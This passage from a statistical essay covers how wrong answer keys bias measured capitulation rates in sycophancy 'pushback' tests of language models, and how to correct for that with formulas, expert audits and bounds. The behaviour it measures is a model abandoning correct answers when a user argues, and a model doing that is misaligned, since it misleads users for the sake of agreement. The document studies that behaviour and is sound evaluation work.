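The share of right answers that a model abandons can't be negative. The notes to Ausvet's online calculator for disease surveys, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, explain that a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity, though in a small test it can also be due to chance. A tester who rounds −1.7 percent up to zero and reports that the model never gives in hides this sign of a problem. The error in the 2 percent row is harder to notice because 3.0 percent is wrong but plausible.

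The error rates must also use the same unit as the rate being corrected. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a food-ordering agent. They point out that their estimate of the check's sensitivity counts recurring types of problem, while the formula requires a rate for individual turns of the conversation. A similar mismatch could arise in SycEval, which counts replies and drops the erroneous ones. An ε measured per question applies to the remaining replies only if the questions with wrong keys lost no more replies than the others.

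The check that Zhang and colleagues studied failed none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever error rates one puts in, so it can't recover the missing defects. A C\* of zero is more informative in a multiple-choice pushback test, because a model that changed none of its marked-right answers must have kept the right ones among them. The formula can still give a negative C in that case, which would suggest that the model changes wrong answers when the tester marks them wrong but not when they match a wrong key.

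### A small denominator

Dividing by 1 − π − π′ magnifies errors in the numerator. The denominator is 0.73 for the careful model but only 0.28 for the newer one, where an error of one point in G\* changes the estimate of D by 3.6 points. The estimate of C hardly changes, because π is tiny and G\* therefore has almost no weight in the formula for C.

The estimate of C becomes unstable when π is large. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 45 percent of the wrong keys in virology, its π would be about 25 percent and its π′ up to 45 percent. At that upper limit, an error of one point in C\* would move the estimate of C by 1.8 points, and an error of one point in G\* would move it by another 0.8.

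The corresponding denominator for a grader is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. It was only 0.09 for Mistral Large grading Gemma's biology answers. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's accuracy with the Rogan–Gladen formula, the intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

### When the two kinds of wrong answer behave differently

The correction takes D mostly from answers marked wrong and applies it to wrong answers that match a wrong key. This fails if the user names the true answer after every ordinary mistake but only sometimes after a mistake that matches a wrong key.

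With the rates supposed earlier (95 percent when the user names the true answer, 20 percent when the user names another wrong one), the careful model's G\* is 72 percent. The correction gives different results depending on how the tester chooses the user's answer on the marked-right questions, although the true C is 2.0 percent in every row:

| How the tester chooses the user's answer | Wrong answers left, out of 20 | Measured C\* | Corrected C |
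|---|---|---|---|
| The most plausible alternative to the key | 16 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| A random option other than the key | 9 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| An answer that an expert has confirmed is false | 4 | 2.4% | 0.3% |

When an expert has checked the user's claims, the measured rate is only 0.4 points too high, and the correction makes it 1.7 points too low. The formula subtracts 19 changes as cases where the model abandoned a wrong answer, but the model did that only 4 times.

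One remedy is to rerun the marked-wrong questions with the user naming another wrong option. In this example, the rerun would give a D of about 20 percent. With that value, the one-equation formula for the expert-checked test gives (22 − 4) / 900, or 2.0 percent. The remedy still assumes that the model is equally likely to abandon both kinds of wrong answer.

Epidemiologists face a version of this problem when ill people remember their past exposures differently from healthy people. Burstyn and Luta (2025) argue in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* that researchers who have checked self-reports against employment records should use those checks to correct for the difference. The equivalent for a pushback test is to measure D separately for wrong answers that match a wrong key, but this requires finding enough such answers.

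### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates. If π, π′, C\* and G\* come from independent samples, a standard approximation for small errors gives the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(C) ≈ [(1 − π′)² Var(C\*) + π² Var(G\*) + (G\* − C)² Var(π) + (C\* − C)² Var(π′)] / (1 − π − π′)²

The multiplier on Var(π) is large when a model corrects many of its mistakes. Wrong keys also inflate the capitulation rates of these models the most, so π needs the most careful measurement for them.

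For the careful model, suppose the standard error is 1 point for π and 6 points for π′. Experts would achieve roughly this precision by checking 200 answers marked right and 50 marked wrong.

| Estimate for the careful model | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected C\* | 2.5% to 4.9% |
| Corrected C, treating π and π′ as exact | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| Corrected C, allowing for error in π and π′ | −0.1% to 4.1% |

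The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and misses the true 2.0 percent. In the last row, π alone contributes nearly 60 percent of the variance. If the tester asked the model an unlimited number of questions but learned nothing more about π and π′, the interval would still extend 1.6 points on each side.

The approximation works poorly close to zero, and the negative limit is a sign of this. A second Ausvet calculator uses simulation instead. It describes each error rate by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. If experts check *n* answers and find *x* wrong, the curve has the parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1. The program draws many values from the curves and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each. For a pushback test, finding 4 wrong answers among 200 would put π between about 0.8 and 5 percent. With the careful model's measured rates, any π above 4.6 percent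 makes C negative, so the test results are some evidence against the top of that range.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use similar limits to correct for a model grader's errors. They estimate a model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but allow the error rates to vary only within a range that the human labels support. This makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce, but introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that also used one pair of error rates for all replies.

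### Mistakes by the grader

In a free-text test such as SycEval, the grader can misread a reply even when the key is right. A multiple-choice test avoids this because a program can compare the model's letter with the letter in the key.

*LazyMem* (2026) counts grading mistakes and answer-key mistakes separately. Three annotators checked 3,768 grades for answers to LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. They overturned 294 grades, or 7.8 percent, and in 293 of those cases the grader had rejected a correct answer. Sometimes it had not matched "last week" to the date in the key. The annotators also found wrong reference answers for 19 of the 314 questions. The test compared 12 methods, so each wrong reference could affect 12 grades, all in the same direction.

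Grader errors can make a model appear to capitulate when it hasn't. Suppose a model never gives up a right answer, but the grader rejects 5 percent of right replies at random. When the model repeats the first answers that the grader accepted, the grader will reject 5 percent of them, and the tester will report a capitulation rate of 5 percent.

The recent corrections address this kind of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to model graders. People label a sample of replies, the tester estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and the formula adjusts the score for the whole test. In simulations with 1,000 graded replies and 200 human labels, the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never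 did, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the grader's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

The method also extends to more than two categories. A pushback test needs four, because each pair of replies can be right then right, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong then wrong. The tester would therefore need a four-by-four table of grading errors. Estimating that table requires enough human-labelled pairs of every kind, but a model that rarely capitulates produces few pairs that go from right to wrong.

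Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this approach with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the grader's average score by the average gap between the human and model labels in the checked sample. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reply that it becomes biased when accuracy differs between the checked sample and the test, while their own method does not, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's biology example, where the error rates do change, a version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was about three times too large. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds the estimated error rates into a significance test, so that a noisy grader does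 not raise the false alarm rate above the tester's chosen limit.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people labelling the sample compare each reply with the answer key, their labels contain the key's errors, and the correction moves the grader's rate towards the rate the key would give. Suppose grading errors raise the careful model's C\* from 3.7 to 8 percent. A perfect correction brings it back to 3.7 percent, not to 2.0. A grader that never misreads a reply would also give 3.7 percent, because it would follow the key and mark "three years" as the right age for peanut.

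Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that when the human labels are wrong, the estimated sensitivity and specificity describe how well the grader agrees with the human rather than with the truth. The estimates can be corrected further if the human's error rates are known and the human and the grader make mistakes independently. If the human's reliability is unknown, a single label per reply is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. Independence is hard to defend in a pushback test, because a human and a model that read the same wrong key will tend to make the same mistake.

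Some graders, however, do not follow the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models wrong reference answers and told them to grade by those. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 99.1 percent to 77.1 percent when the wrong reference was plausible, and to 49.8 percent when it was taken at random from another question. The graders often rejected an answer that matched the wrong reference, apparently because they relied on their own knowledge instead. But GPT-5 followed a plausible wrong reference 98.1 percent of the time.

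SycEval's grader was a version of GPT-4o, so it may have overruled some wrong keys in the same way. That would lower π, because the grader would mark some incorrect answers as wrong even though they matched the key. A tester who calibrated the grader against key-based human labels would count those decisions as grading errors and correct for them. This would bring the effect of the wrong keys back into the result. Replacing the grader with a newer one that follows instructions more closely could do the same.

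The grader corrections can remove both grader errors and key errors if experts label the sample from current medical evidence, without consulting the key. The estimated sensitivity and specificity then include the key's mistakes as well as the grader's. But these estimates also depend on which wrong answers the model gives, so the experts have to label replies from each model the tester wants to compare.

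## Correcting the rate by re-checking a sample of items

The formulas in the previous section estimate how many of a model's changes began from a wrong answer, but don't show which ones. They also take D from questions that may not resemble the ones with wrong keys. A tester can avoid both problems by paying clinicians to look up the true answers to some of the questions.

### Scoring every item and auditing some

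Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. In the first phase, the tester scores every item with the answer key, which takes little effort but is sometimes wrong. In the second, experts work out the true answer, T, for some items. The tester sets each item's chance of selection in advance and weights each item the experts check by one divided by that chance, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items.

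The estimate of C is then a ratio of two weighted totals:

C = (weight of audited answers that are right and changed) / (weight of audited answers that are right)

The tester can also split the marked-right answers into those that the model changed and those that it kept, and audit a different share of each. Let N₁ be the number changed and N₂ the number kept, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of audited answers in each group that turn out to be right. Then

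C = N₁s₁ / [N₁s₁ + N₂s₂]

D = N₁(1 − s₁) / [N₁(1 − s₁) + N₂(1 − s₂)]

In the invented test, the careful model changed 34 of the 920 answers that the key marked right and kept 886. If experts checked all 920, they would find that 18 of the 34 and 882 of the 886 were actually right. C, the share of right answers the model changed, would be 18/900, or 2 percent. D, the share of wrong answers it changed, would be 16/20, or 80 percent.

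*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the method of re-checking a sample to work by Neyman, Cochran and Bose between 1938 and 1943, in which an investigator takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it. Evans, Guttman and colleagues describe how the method came to be applied to wrong labels. Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a proportion requires both the false positive and the false negative rate, and in the early 1970s Tenenbein proposed estimating them by running a perfect classifier on part of the sample.

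### A random audit and the difference estimator

Suppose the tester can afford 134 checks and picks 134 of the 920 marked-right answers at random. For each answer, let Ŷ be 1 if the tester recorded a capitulation and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 only if the model really gave up a right answer. The *difference estimator* takes the average of Ŷ over all the answers and adds the average error found in the audit:

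share of real capitulations = average of Ŷ over all 920 + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the audited 134

The first term is the measured rate, 3.7 percent. Y − Ŷ is −1 when the model left a wrong answer and 0 in every other case, so the second term subtracts the share of audited answers that were really corrections. If the experts find two of them, the estimate is 3.7 − 1.5, or 2.2 percent. (This is a share of all 920 answers. Dividing it by the share that are truly right, about 98 percent, gives C.)

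*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference, a method for correcting a model grader, uses this same formula. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it in 1976. The estimate is right on average, however bad the answer key is, if the tester picks the audited items at random and the experts are right.

The corrected rate can still be far off in any one audit. Only 16 of the 920 answers need correcting, so a random check of 134 finds an average of 2.3 of them. The standard error is √(0.0174 × 0.9826 / 134), or about 1.1 percentage points, on a correction of 1.7 points. (It falls to 1.0 after adjusting for the audit covering a seventh of the answers.) About 8 percent of such audits would find none of the 16 and leave the measured rate unchanged, while an audit that found five would put the corrected rate just below zero.

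PPI++, a tuned version, multiplies Ŷ by a factor λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best λ is the share of changed answers that had been right, 18/34, or 0.53, so each recorded change counts as roughly half a capitulation. This lowers the standard error to about 0.8 points. In simulations with yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues found that tuning typically made the intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower. But a random sample of 134 contains only about five changed answers, and the estimate of λ depends on those five.

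### Checking only the answers that changed

An answer that the model kept can't be a capitulation, regardless of the key. Only the 34 changed answers can affect the numerator of C, so the tester can have experts check just those. The experts find 16 wrong keys. That leaves 18 real capitulations among the other 904 answers, or 2.0 percent.

This calculation leaves the four wrong answers that the model kept in the denominator. To see how much they matter, let A be the number of right answers that the model abandoned, B the wrong answers that it left and U the wrong answers that it kept, out of N answers marked right. The true rate and the estimate are

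C = A / (N − B − U)

C′ = A / (N − B)

Dividing one by the other gives

C′ = C × [1 − U / (N − B)]

B and U together make up a share π of N, so U / (N − B) can't be larger than π. The estimate is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most a fraction π of the true rate. For the careful model, it is too low by 4/904 of the true rate, giving 1.99 percent instead of 2.00. For the obstinate model, which kept 19 of its 20 wrong answers, the estimate is 27/919, or 2.9 percent instead of 3. Reviewing both models' changes takes at most 62 checks and ranks the careful model first.

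The shortcut is less safe when π is large. If a quarter of the marked-right answers are wrong and the model keeps all of those wrong answers, a true rate of 20 percent would be measured as 15 percent. A quarter is the upper limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the virology questions.

The correction in the previous section needed about 250 expert checks and gave an interval from −0.1 to 4.1 percent. Checking the 34 changes gives a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of questions in the test, and more auditing can't reduce that part.

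With a budget of 134 checks, the tester could use the other 100 on a random sample of the 886 kept answers. Only four of the 886 are wrong, so the sample contains none of them 62 percent of the time and exactly one 32 percent of the time. If the experts find one, the tester estimates that 8.86 of the 886 are wrong. C then moves from 1.99 to 2.01 percent, while D drops from 100 percent to 16 / (16 + 8.86), or 64 percent. If they find two, D drops to 47 percent, so no possible result from this sample gives the true 80 percent.

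| Which marked-right answers the experts check | Checks | Estimate of C | Estimate of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% (uncorrected) | None |
| A random sample | 134 | 2.0% on average, standard error 1.1 points | Depends on about three wrong answers |
| **All changes** | **34** | **2.0%** | **100%, whatever the true rate** |
| All changes and 100 kept answers, with no wrong key among the 100 | 134 | 2.0% | 100% |
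| All changes and 100 kept answers, with one wrong key among the 100 | 134 | 2.0% | 64% |
| All answers | 920 | 2.0% | 80% |

### How to divide the experts' time

Survey statisticians have a rule, which Mozer credits to a 1934 paper by Neyman, for splitting a fixed number of checks between groups. Each group's share should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity the check reveals. A group gets more checks if it is large or if its results are hard to predict.

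When estimating C, checking a changed answer determines whether a whole capitulation counts, and the two outcomes are about equally likely. Checking a kept answer almost always confirms the key, and when it doesn't, it removes only one answer from a denominator of about 900. Neyman's rule therefore assigns 93 percent of the checks (28 out of 30) to changed answers, although there are 26 times as many kept ones. When estimating D, it assigns 93 percent to kept answers instead, so no single audit is efficient for both. To apply the rule, the tester must first guess the standard deviations or estimate them from a small pilot.

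When a model capitulates frequently, it changes too many answers to check them all. A model that changed 40 percent of the answers marked right would produce 368 changes. If 16 of those original answers were actually wrong, checking a random sample of 100 changes would leave a standard error of about 0.4 points on C, which is small compared with a rate of 40 percent.

An audit of the marked-right answers does not cover the 80 answers marked wrong, of which 20 are right. Checking all 80 adds fairly little work, for a total of 114 checks including the 34 changes. It gives a good estimate of D for the model's ordinary mistakes, 48 out of 60, though the model may respond differently when its wrong answer matches a wrong key. It can also change the estimate of C. If the model gave up six of the 20 right answers marked wrong, as in an earlier example, it abandoned 24 of its 920 right answers, or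 2.6 percent, rather than the 2.0 percent found by auditing only the marked-right answers.

In a multiple-choice test, experts need to audit a question only once, even if ten models changed their answers to it, because the true answer depends on the question and not on the model's reply. But the tester still has to calculate the correction separately for each model. Mozer shows that pooling the audited items from two groups and applying the average correction to both leaves the difference between them as biased as before, however many items the experts check.

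In a free-text test, the experts may have to judge each model's replies separately. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates for each model before reusing one model's correction for another. The tester should not use the same correction for two models if the interval for the difference between their rates excludes zero. Even if the interval includes zero, that alone doesn't justify sharing the correction, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

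### Discrepant analysis in diagnostic testing

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have used a similar shortcut, called *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an established one on every patient, and use a third test only where the first two disagree. If the third test contradicts the established one, they change the established test's result and recalculate the new test's accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such tests, advises against this method in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

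The FDA gives an example with 220 patients in which a new test and an established one agree on 211. A perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine, and revising the established test's results to match the third test raises the agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. But the two tests were both wrong on seven of the 211 patients, including six who had the disease and tested negative on both. The new test's sensitivity was 91 percent when measured against the established test and appears to be 98 percent after the revision. Its true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86 percent.

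Discrepant analysis rechecks only the disagreements, so it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test used for rechecking with a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is. The established test's own errors often make the new test look worse than it is, so the two biases can partly cancel. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, conclude that either the original or the revised figure may be closer to the truth.

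Published evaluations of diagnostic tests differ in whether they revise results after rechecking conflicts. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports results for 58 specimens tested for a second bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*. The new test disagreed with the reference on three of them. After a retest of those three, its sensitivity rose from 91 to 100 percent and its specificity from 96 to 100. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 conflicting results. A third test supported the new system on 55 of them, but the evaluators changed none of the original results, partly because they had used the third test only on the conflicting results.

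A tester who re-checks only the answers marked wrong makes the same mistake about first-answer accuracy. In the invented test, the experts would find that 20 of the 80 answers marked wrong were right, and the model's measured accuracy would rise from 92 to 94 percent. Its true accuracy is 92 percent, because another 20 answers are wrong but marked right. The original figure was correct only because the two sets of errors happened to cancel out, and the re-check removed just one of them.

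Checking only the changes works better for C because the unchecked errors affect only its large denominator. The six patients whom both tests missed are 12 percent of the 51 with the disease, whereas the four unchecked wrong answers are 0.4 percent of C's denominator of 904. The FDA's criticism fully applies to D. The experts can discover that an answer was wrong only if the model changed it, so D comes out at 100 percent even for the obstinate model, whose true rate is 5 percent.

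The FDA's alternative is to check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then calculate adjusted estimates. In a pushback test, the same design would mean checking all the changed answers and some of the kept ones. Hawkins and colleagues calculate the ratio and its standard error for an invented study of 3,000 specimens. They divide the specimens into four groups by the results of the two tests and check 200 from each. The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6 percent, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 90 percent when it is measured against the imperfect reference. Checking specimens at random would take about 1,450 checks instead of 800 to reach the same precision.

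Re-checking a sample saves less work when the errors are rare and hidden among the agreements. The FDA warned in its 2003 draft of the *Statistical Guidance* that the sample may have to be so large that checking everything is simpler. A tester who wants to know D faces roughly this problem, with four wrong answers to find among 886.

### When the experts make mistakes

So far the experts have always been right. In practice they will reject some good keys and accept some bad ones. Let *a* be the share of right keys that they reject and *b* the share of wrong keys that they accept. When they check the careful model's 34 changes, they will count

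18(1 − *a*) + 16*b*

as real capitulations.

| How the experts judge the keys | Right keys rejected, *a* | Wrong keys accepted, *b* | Estimate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| With equal errors in both directions | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| By deferring to the key | 5% | 30% | 2.4% |
| By objecting too readily | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

All of these estimates are closer to the truth than the uncorrected 3.7 percent. The estimate of D is much more sensitive to the experts' errors. If the experts check every answer, miss no wrong keys and reject just 5 percent of the right ones, they will wrongly reject about 44 of the 882 right answers that the model kept. Each of these will be counted as a wrong answer that the model kept, and the estimate of D will fall from 80 to 26 percent. The tester might not notice the problem, because the experts would reject about 7 percent of the keys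 overall, close to the 7.4 percent of MedQA questions that clinicians judged unfit in the audit by Saab and colleagues.

The tester can reduce *b* by not showing the experts the key. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, Ye and colleagues gave each physician only the patient's notes and the question, and hid the original and recomputed labels. In a pushback test, the experts should also not know which answer the model gave first or which one the user argued for. An expert who knows that the model switched from "three years" to "six months" may suspect that the key is out of date, or that the model gave in. The tester can ask the experts for every acceptable option in a multiple-choice test, or show them the two answers in random order in a free-text test.

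Experts who receive only items where the model changed its answer may also guess why those items were chosen. Nearly half of the careful model's 34 changes involve a wrong key, and a clinician who notices this will start to expect errors. Adding some items where the model kept its answer makes the selection harder to guess, which is a better reason to include them than the tiny improvement in C.

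Clinicians also disagree with each other. Ye and colleagues had only one physician review each case, and they acknowledge that this can't show how much physicians differ. With a panel, the tester must decide how to count split votes. Suppose the panel accepts the key on 14 of the 34 changes, rejects it on 14 and splits on six. Counting the six as wrong keys gives a C of 14/900, or 1.6 percent, and counting them as right gives 20/906, or 2.2 percent. The FDA suggests a similar pair of calculations when a diagnostic test gives an equivocal result, because discarding such results usually introduces bias.

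### Estimating the experts' error rates from their disagreements

*Latent-class models* estimate the true answers and the experts' error rates together, without treating any expert as perfect. The best known for human raters is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each expert makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to update the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. An expert who often disagrees with the others ends up with less influence on the estimated answers.

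In 1980, Hui and Walter published a model for two diagnostic tests used in two populations with different rates of disease. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The test results then provide six independent frequencies, just enough to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease. In a pushback audit, two clinicians could serve as the tests, and the changed and kept answers as the populations. The rates of wrong keys do differ for the careful model, at 47 percent among changed answers and 0.5 percent among kept ones. But the changed answers probably include more hard questions, on which clinicians make more mistakes, so the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful.

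Both models, in their standard form, assume that the raters err independently given the true answer. If two clinicians each accept 30 percent of wrong keys and their mistakes are independent, they both accept a wrong key 9 percent of the time, or on one or two of the 16 questions. If they learned the same outdated advice, they could both accept nearly 30 percent, or about five. A latent-class model would treat their agreement on those five as strong evidence that the key is right.

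Adding a third clinician does not make it possible to test whether the clinicians' mistakes are independent. Three clinicians who each accept or reject a key produce seven independent frequencies, and the model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns. Hawkins and colleagues consider the independence assumption highly questionable in most diagnostic studies. One reason, given in the FDA's 2003 draft, is that a new test often measures the same substance as the old one. Similarly, clinicians who trained from the same textbooks as the exam writer may share the writer's mistakes. Later models relax the assumption, but they need more raters or outside information.

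*Interval estimation for a proportion using a double-sampling scheme* covers the case in which the second classifier can also be wrong. For a pushback test, improving the second classifier may help more. Two clinicians who look up the current guideline are less likely to share an outdated belief than two who answer from memory.

### Using language models as auditors

Language models can check far more questions than clinicians can, but the judgments of several copies of one model are not independent. Ye and colleagues note that a majority vote among their five copies of Gemini would not catch an error if all five misunderstood a scoring rule in the same way.

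The physician checks also can't show how many errors the models missed. One physician reviewed seven labels that the models had flagged and agreed with every objection. The larger review concentrated on the biggest disagreements, which is an efficient way to find and repair errors. But like discrepant analysis, it did not check the labels on which both versions agreed.

A pushback test makes shared mistakes especially likely. The wrong keys that affect C\* are the ones the tested model matched, so an auditor from the same model family may well give the same wrong answer and approve the key. If the auditor approved 12 of the 16 wrong keys among the careful model's changes, the corrected rate would be 30/916, or 3.3 percent, hardly lower than the uncorrected 3.7 percent. A tester could easily conclude from this that the answer key was sound.

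Models are more useful in the first phase, where one can judge every key before clinicians check random samples of the keys it accepted and the keys it rejected. The difference estimator corrects for this model's mistakes on average, even if the tested model makes many of the same ones. Chen and colleagues outline a version in which the chance of an expert check depends on the item and the model's verdict, so clinicians can concentrate on suspicious items as long as the weights account for the unequal chances.

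The clinicians' sample is less useful if the tester also trains the auditing model on it, because the model will look more accurate on those items than on the rest. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies the dependence that arises when training items overlap with those used for the correction. Mozer describes a remedy called cross-prediction, in which the tester splits the sample so that the model is never applied to an item it was trained on.

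### Deleting, re-keying and reweighting

Repairing only the wrong keys that the experts found does very little if the audit covered only a random sample. In an audit of 134 of the 920 answers, experts find on average about three of the 20 wrong keys. Repairing those lowers the careful model's rate from 3.7 to about 3.5 percent. Mozer derives that when researchers correct labels only where they have checked them, checking a share *f* of the labels leaves a share 1 − *f* of the bias, which is 85 percent here. The weights remove this remaining bias by making each error found also count for errors in the unchecked answers.

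Once the experts have checked every changed answer, the tester can either delete the 16 questions with wrong keys or replace the keys. Either way, C is 18/904. With new keys, the 16 first answers are marked wrong, but the tester should not just add them to the correction rate, because the experts found only the wrong answers that the model abandoned. The tester may also have to repeat the pushback for these questions. When an answer is marked wrong, the script has the user argue for the keyed answer, but in some of these conversations the user argued for a different wrong answer.

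Deleting every question that looks doubtful can make the capitulation rate too low. Suppose a panel flags 100 of the 920 marked-right answers, including all 20 with a wrong key and 80 to hard questions whose keys are right. If the careful model gave up eight of those 80 right answers, deleting all 100 questions leaves 10 capitulations among 820 answers, or 1.2 percent. The deletion removes the wrong keys, but it also removes many of the questions on which the model was most likely to give in. Replacing the 20 wrong keys and keeping the 80 hard questions gives the correct rate of 2.0 percent.

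Reweighting is a compromise for questions on which the experts disagree. The tester weights each answer by the estimated probability that its key is right, then divides the total weight of the changed answers by the total weight of all the answers. For the panel that split on six of the 34 changes, weighting each of the six at one half gives a rate of 17/903, or 1.9 percent. This method uses all the questions, but it treats the share of experts who accept a key as the probability that the key is right. If four of six clinicians accept an outdated key, the true probability may be well below two thirds.

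Some questions have no correct answer because they lack necessary information. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping these and changing the key to "not available", so that a model gets credit for declining to answer. Such questions could be useful in a pushback test. For example, if a question refers to an ECG that the model hasn't seen, the model should say that it can't interpret it, and the tester can then check whether it invents a reading when the user insists.

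Any of these repairs makes new results hard to compare with older ones. Ye and colleagues audited the original release of MedCalc-Bench because most published scores came from it, although its developers had begun to publish corrected versions. A tester who changes the answer key of a pushback test can keep results comparable by publishing each model's rate under the old and new keys, along with a list of the changed questions.

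## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the key has not been checked

Many testers can't pay clinicians to check even a few dozen answers, and someone reading a published capitulation rate often can't see the answers. They know C\* and the measured accuracy p, and perhaps the result of an audit of a similar question set. The test's own data can't show how many keys are wrong, and *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers have to get such error rates from outside the test data. But a tester can still work out which true rates fit the measured one and how many wrong keys would overturn a conclusion.

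### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a tester is willing to assume that at most a share λ of the marked-right answers are wrong, so π is no larger than λ. The careful model in the invented test changed 34 of its 920 marked-right answers, and a λ of 3 percent allows for about 28 wrong ones. At one extreme, the model changed all 28 of these, which leaves only 6 real capitulations. At the other, it changed none of them, and all 34 changes were real. In general,

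(C\* − λ) / (1 − λ) ≤ C ≤ C\* / (1 − λ)

The tester replaces a negative lower limit with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. For the careful model, the bounds are 0.7 and 3.8 percent, and the true rate is 2.0 percent.

These bounds come from Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, who proved that nobody can narrow them without further information. They also derived a wider pair, C\* − λ and C\* + λ, for a different quantity. In a pushback test, this would be the capitulation rate if the model had started from the right answer on all 920 questions, including those it actually got wrong. For the careful model that rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. The two quantities are equal if errors strike at random, which is a common assumption in statistics but a doubtful one for answer keys. The narrower bounds on C don't need it,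 because C covers only first answers that were right. (Strictly, they cover only the right answers that the tester marked right.)

A tester who can estimate ε but not r can set λ to ε/p, because π = εr/p and r can't exceed 1. In the invented test, ε/p is 0.04/0.92, or 4.3 percent, and the bounds become 0 and 3.9 percent. The lower bound reaches zero when λ equals C\*, which Horowitz and Manski call the identification breakdown point. Beyond it, the tester can't rule out that the model never gave up a right answer.

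The bounds are of little use when many of the keyed answers are wrong. A third of the keyed answers to the virology questions in MMLU are wrong, so λ would be 55 percent for a model with an accuracy of 60 percent. A measured capitulation rate of 20 percent would then be compatible with any true rate from 0 to 44 percent.

When the key has few errors and the measured rate is low, the upper limit is more informative than the lower one. GPT-OSS-120B changed 0.41 percent of its marked-right answers in the test by Ping and colleagues. Even if 3 percent of those answers were wrong, its true rate could not exceed 0.42 percent, apart from sampling error. Key errors can make a steady model appear to capitulate, but they can hide very little capitulation when the measured rate is this low. When the measured rate is very high, the lower limit is more informative. GPT-5's 88.4 percent on PubMedQA would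 have bounds of 88.0 and 91.1 percent at the same λ.

The weak point is the choice of λ. Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, criticised a risk analysis that took 70 percent as the lower bound on the share of lung cancers due to smoking. Greenland asked why the bound was 70 and not 67 or 75, and whether its developers, if completely certain of 70, were less certain of 75, and by how much. He suspected a preference for round numbers, and remarked that people who counted in twelves would have chosen eight or nine twelfths instead.

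The same objection applies to a λ of 3 percent. The careful model's lower limit is 1.7 percent if λ is 2 percent, and zero if λ is 4 percent, so a tester could pick the λ that suits the conclusion. A better approach is to take λ from the upper confidence limit of an audit and report the lower limit for several values of λ. Even an audit that finds no wrong keys does not justify a λ of zero.

### When wrong keys cannot have reversed a ranking

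Pushback tests are often used to find out which of two models capitulates more. It follows from the bounds that wrong keys alone can't have reversed the models' order if their measured rates differ by more than the larger of their two π values.

To prove it, let A be the model with the higher measured rate, B the other one, and *m* the larger π. As the share of wrong answers grows, the lower limit falls and the upper limit rises, so both limits remain valid if we use *m* for both models:

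C(A) ≥ (C\*(A) − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

C(B) ≤ C\*(B) / (1 − *m*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

C(A) − C(B) ≥ (C\*(A) − C\*(B) − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If the measured gap is larger than *m*, the right-hand side is positive, so A also has the higher true rate. A tester who doesn't know the π values can use ε/p instead, with the lower of the two accuracies as p.

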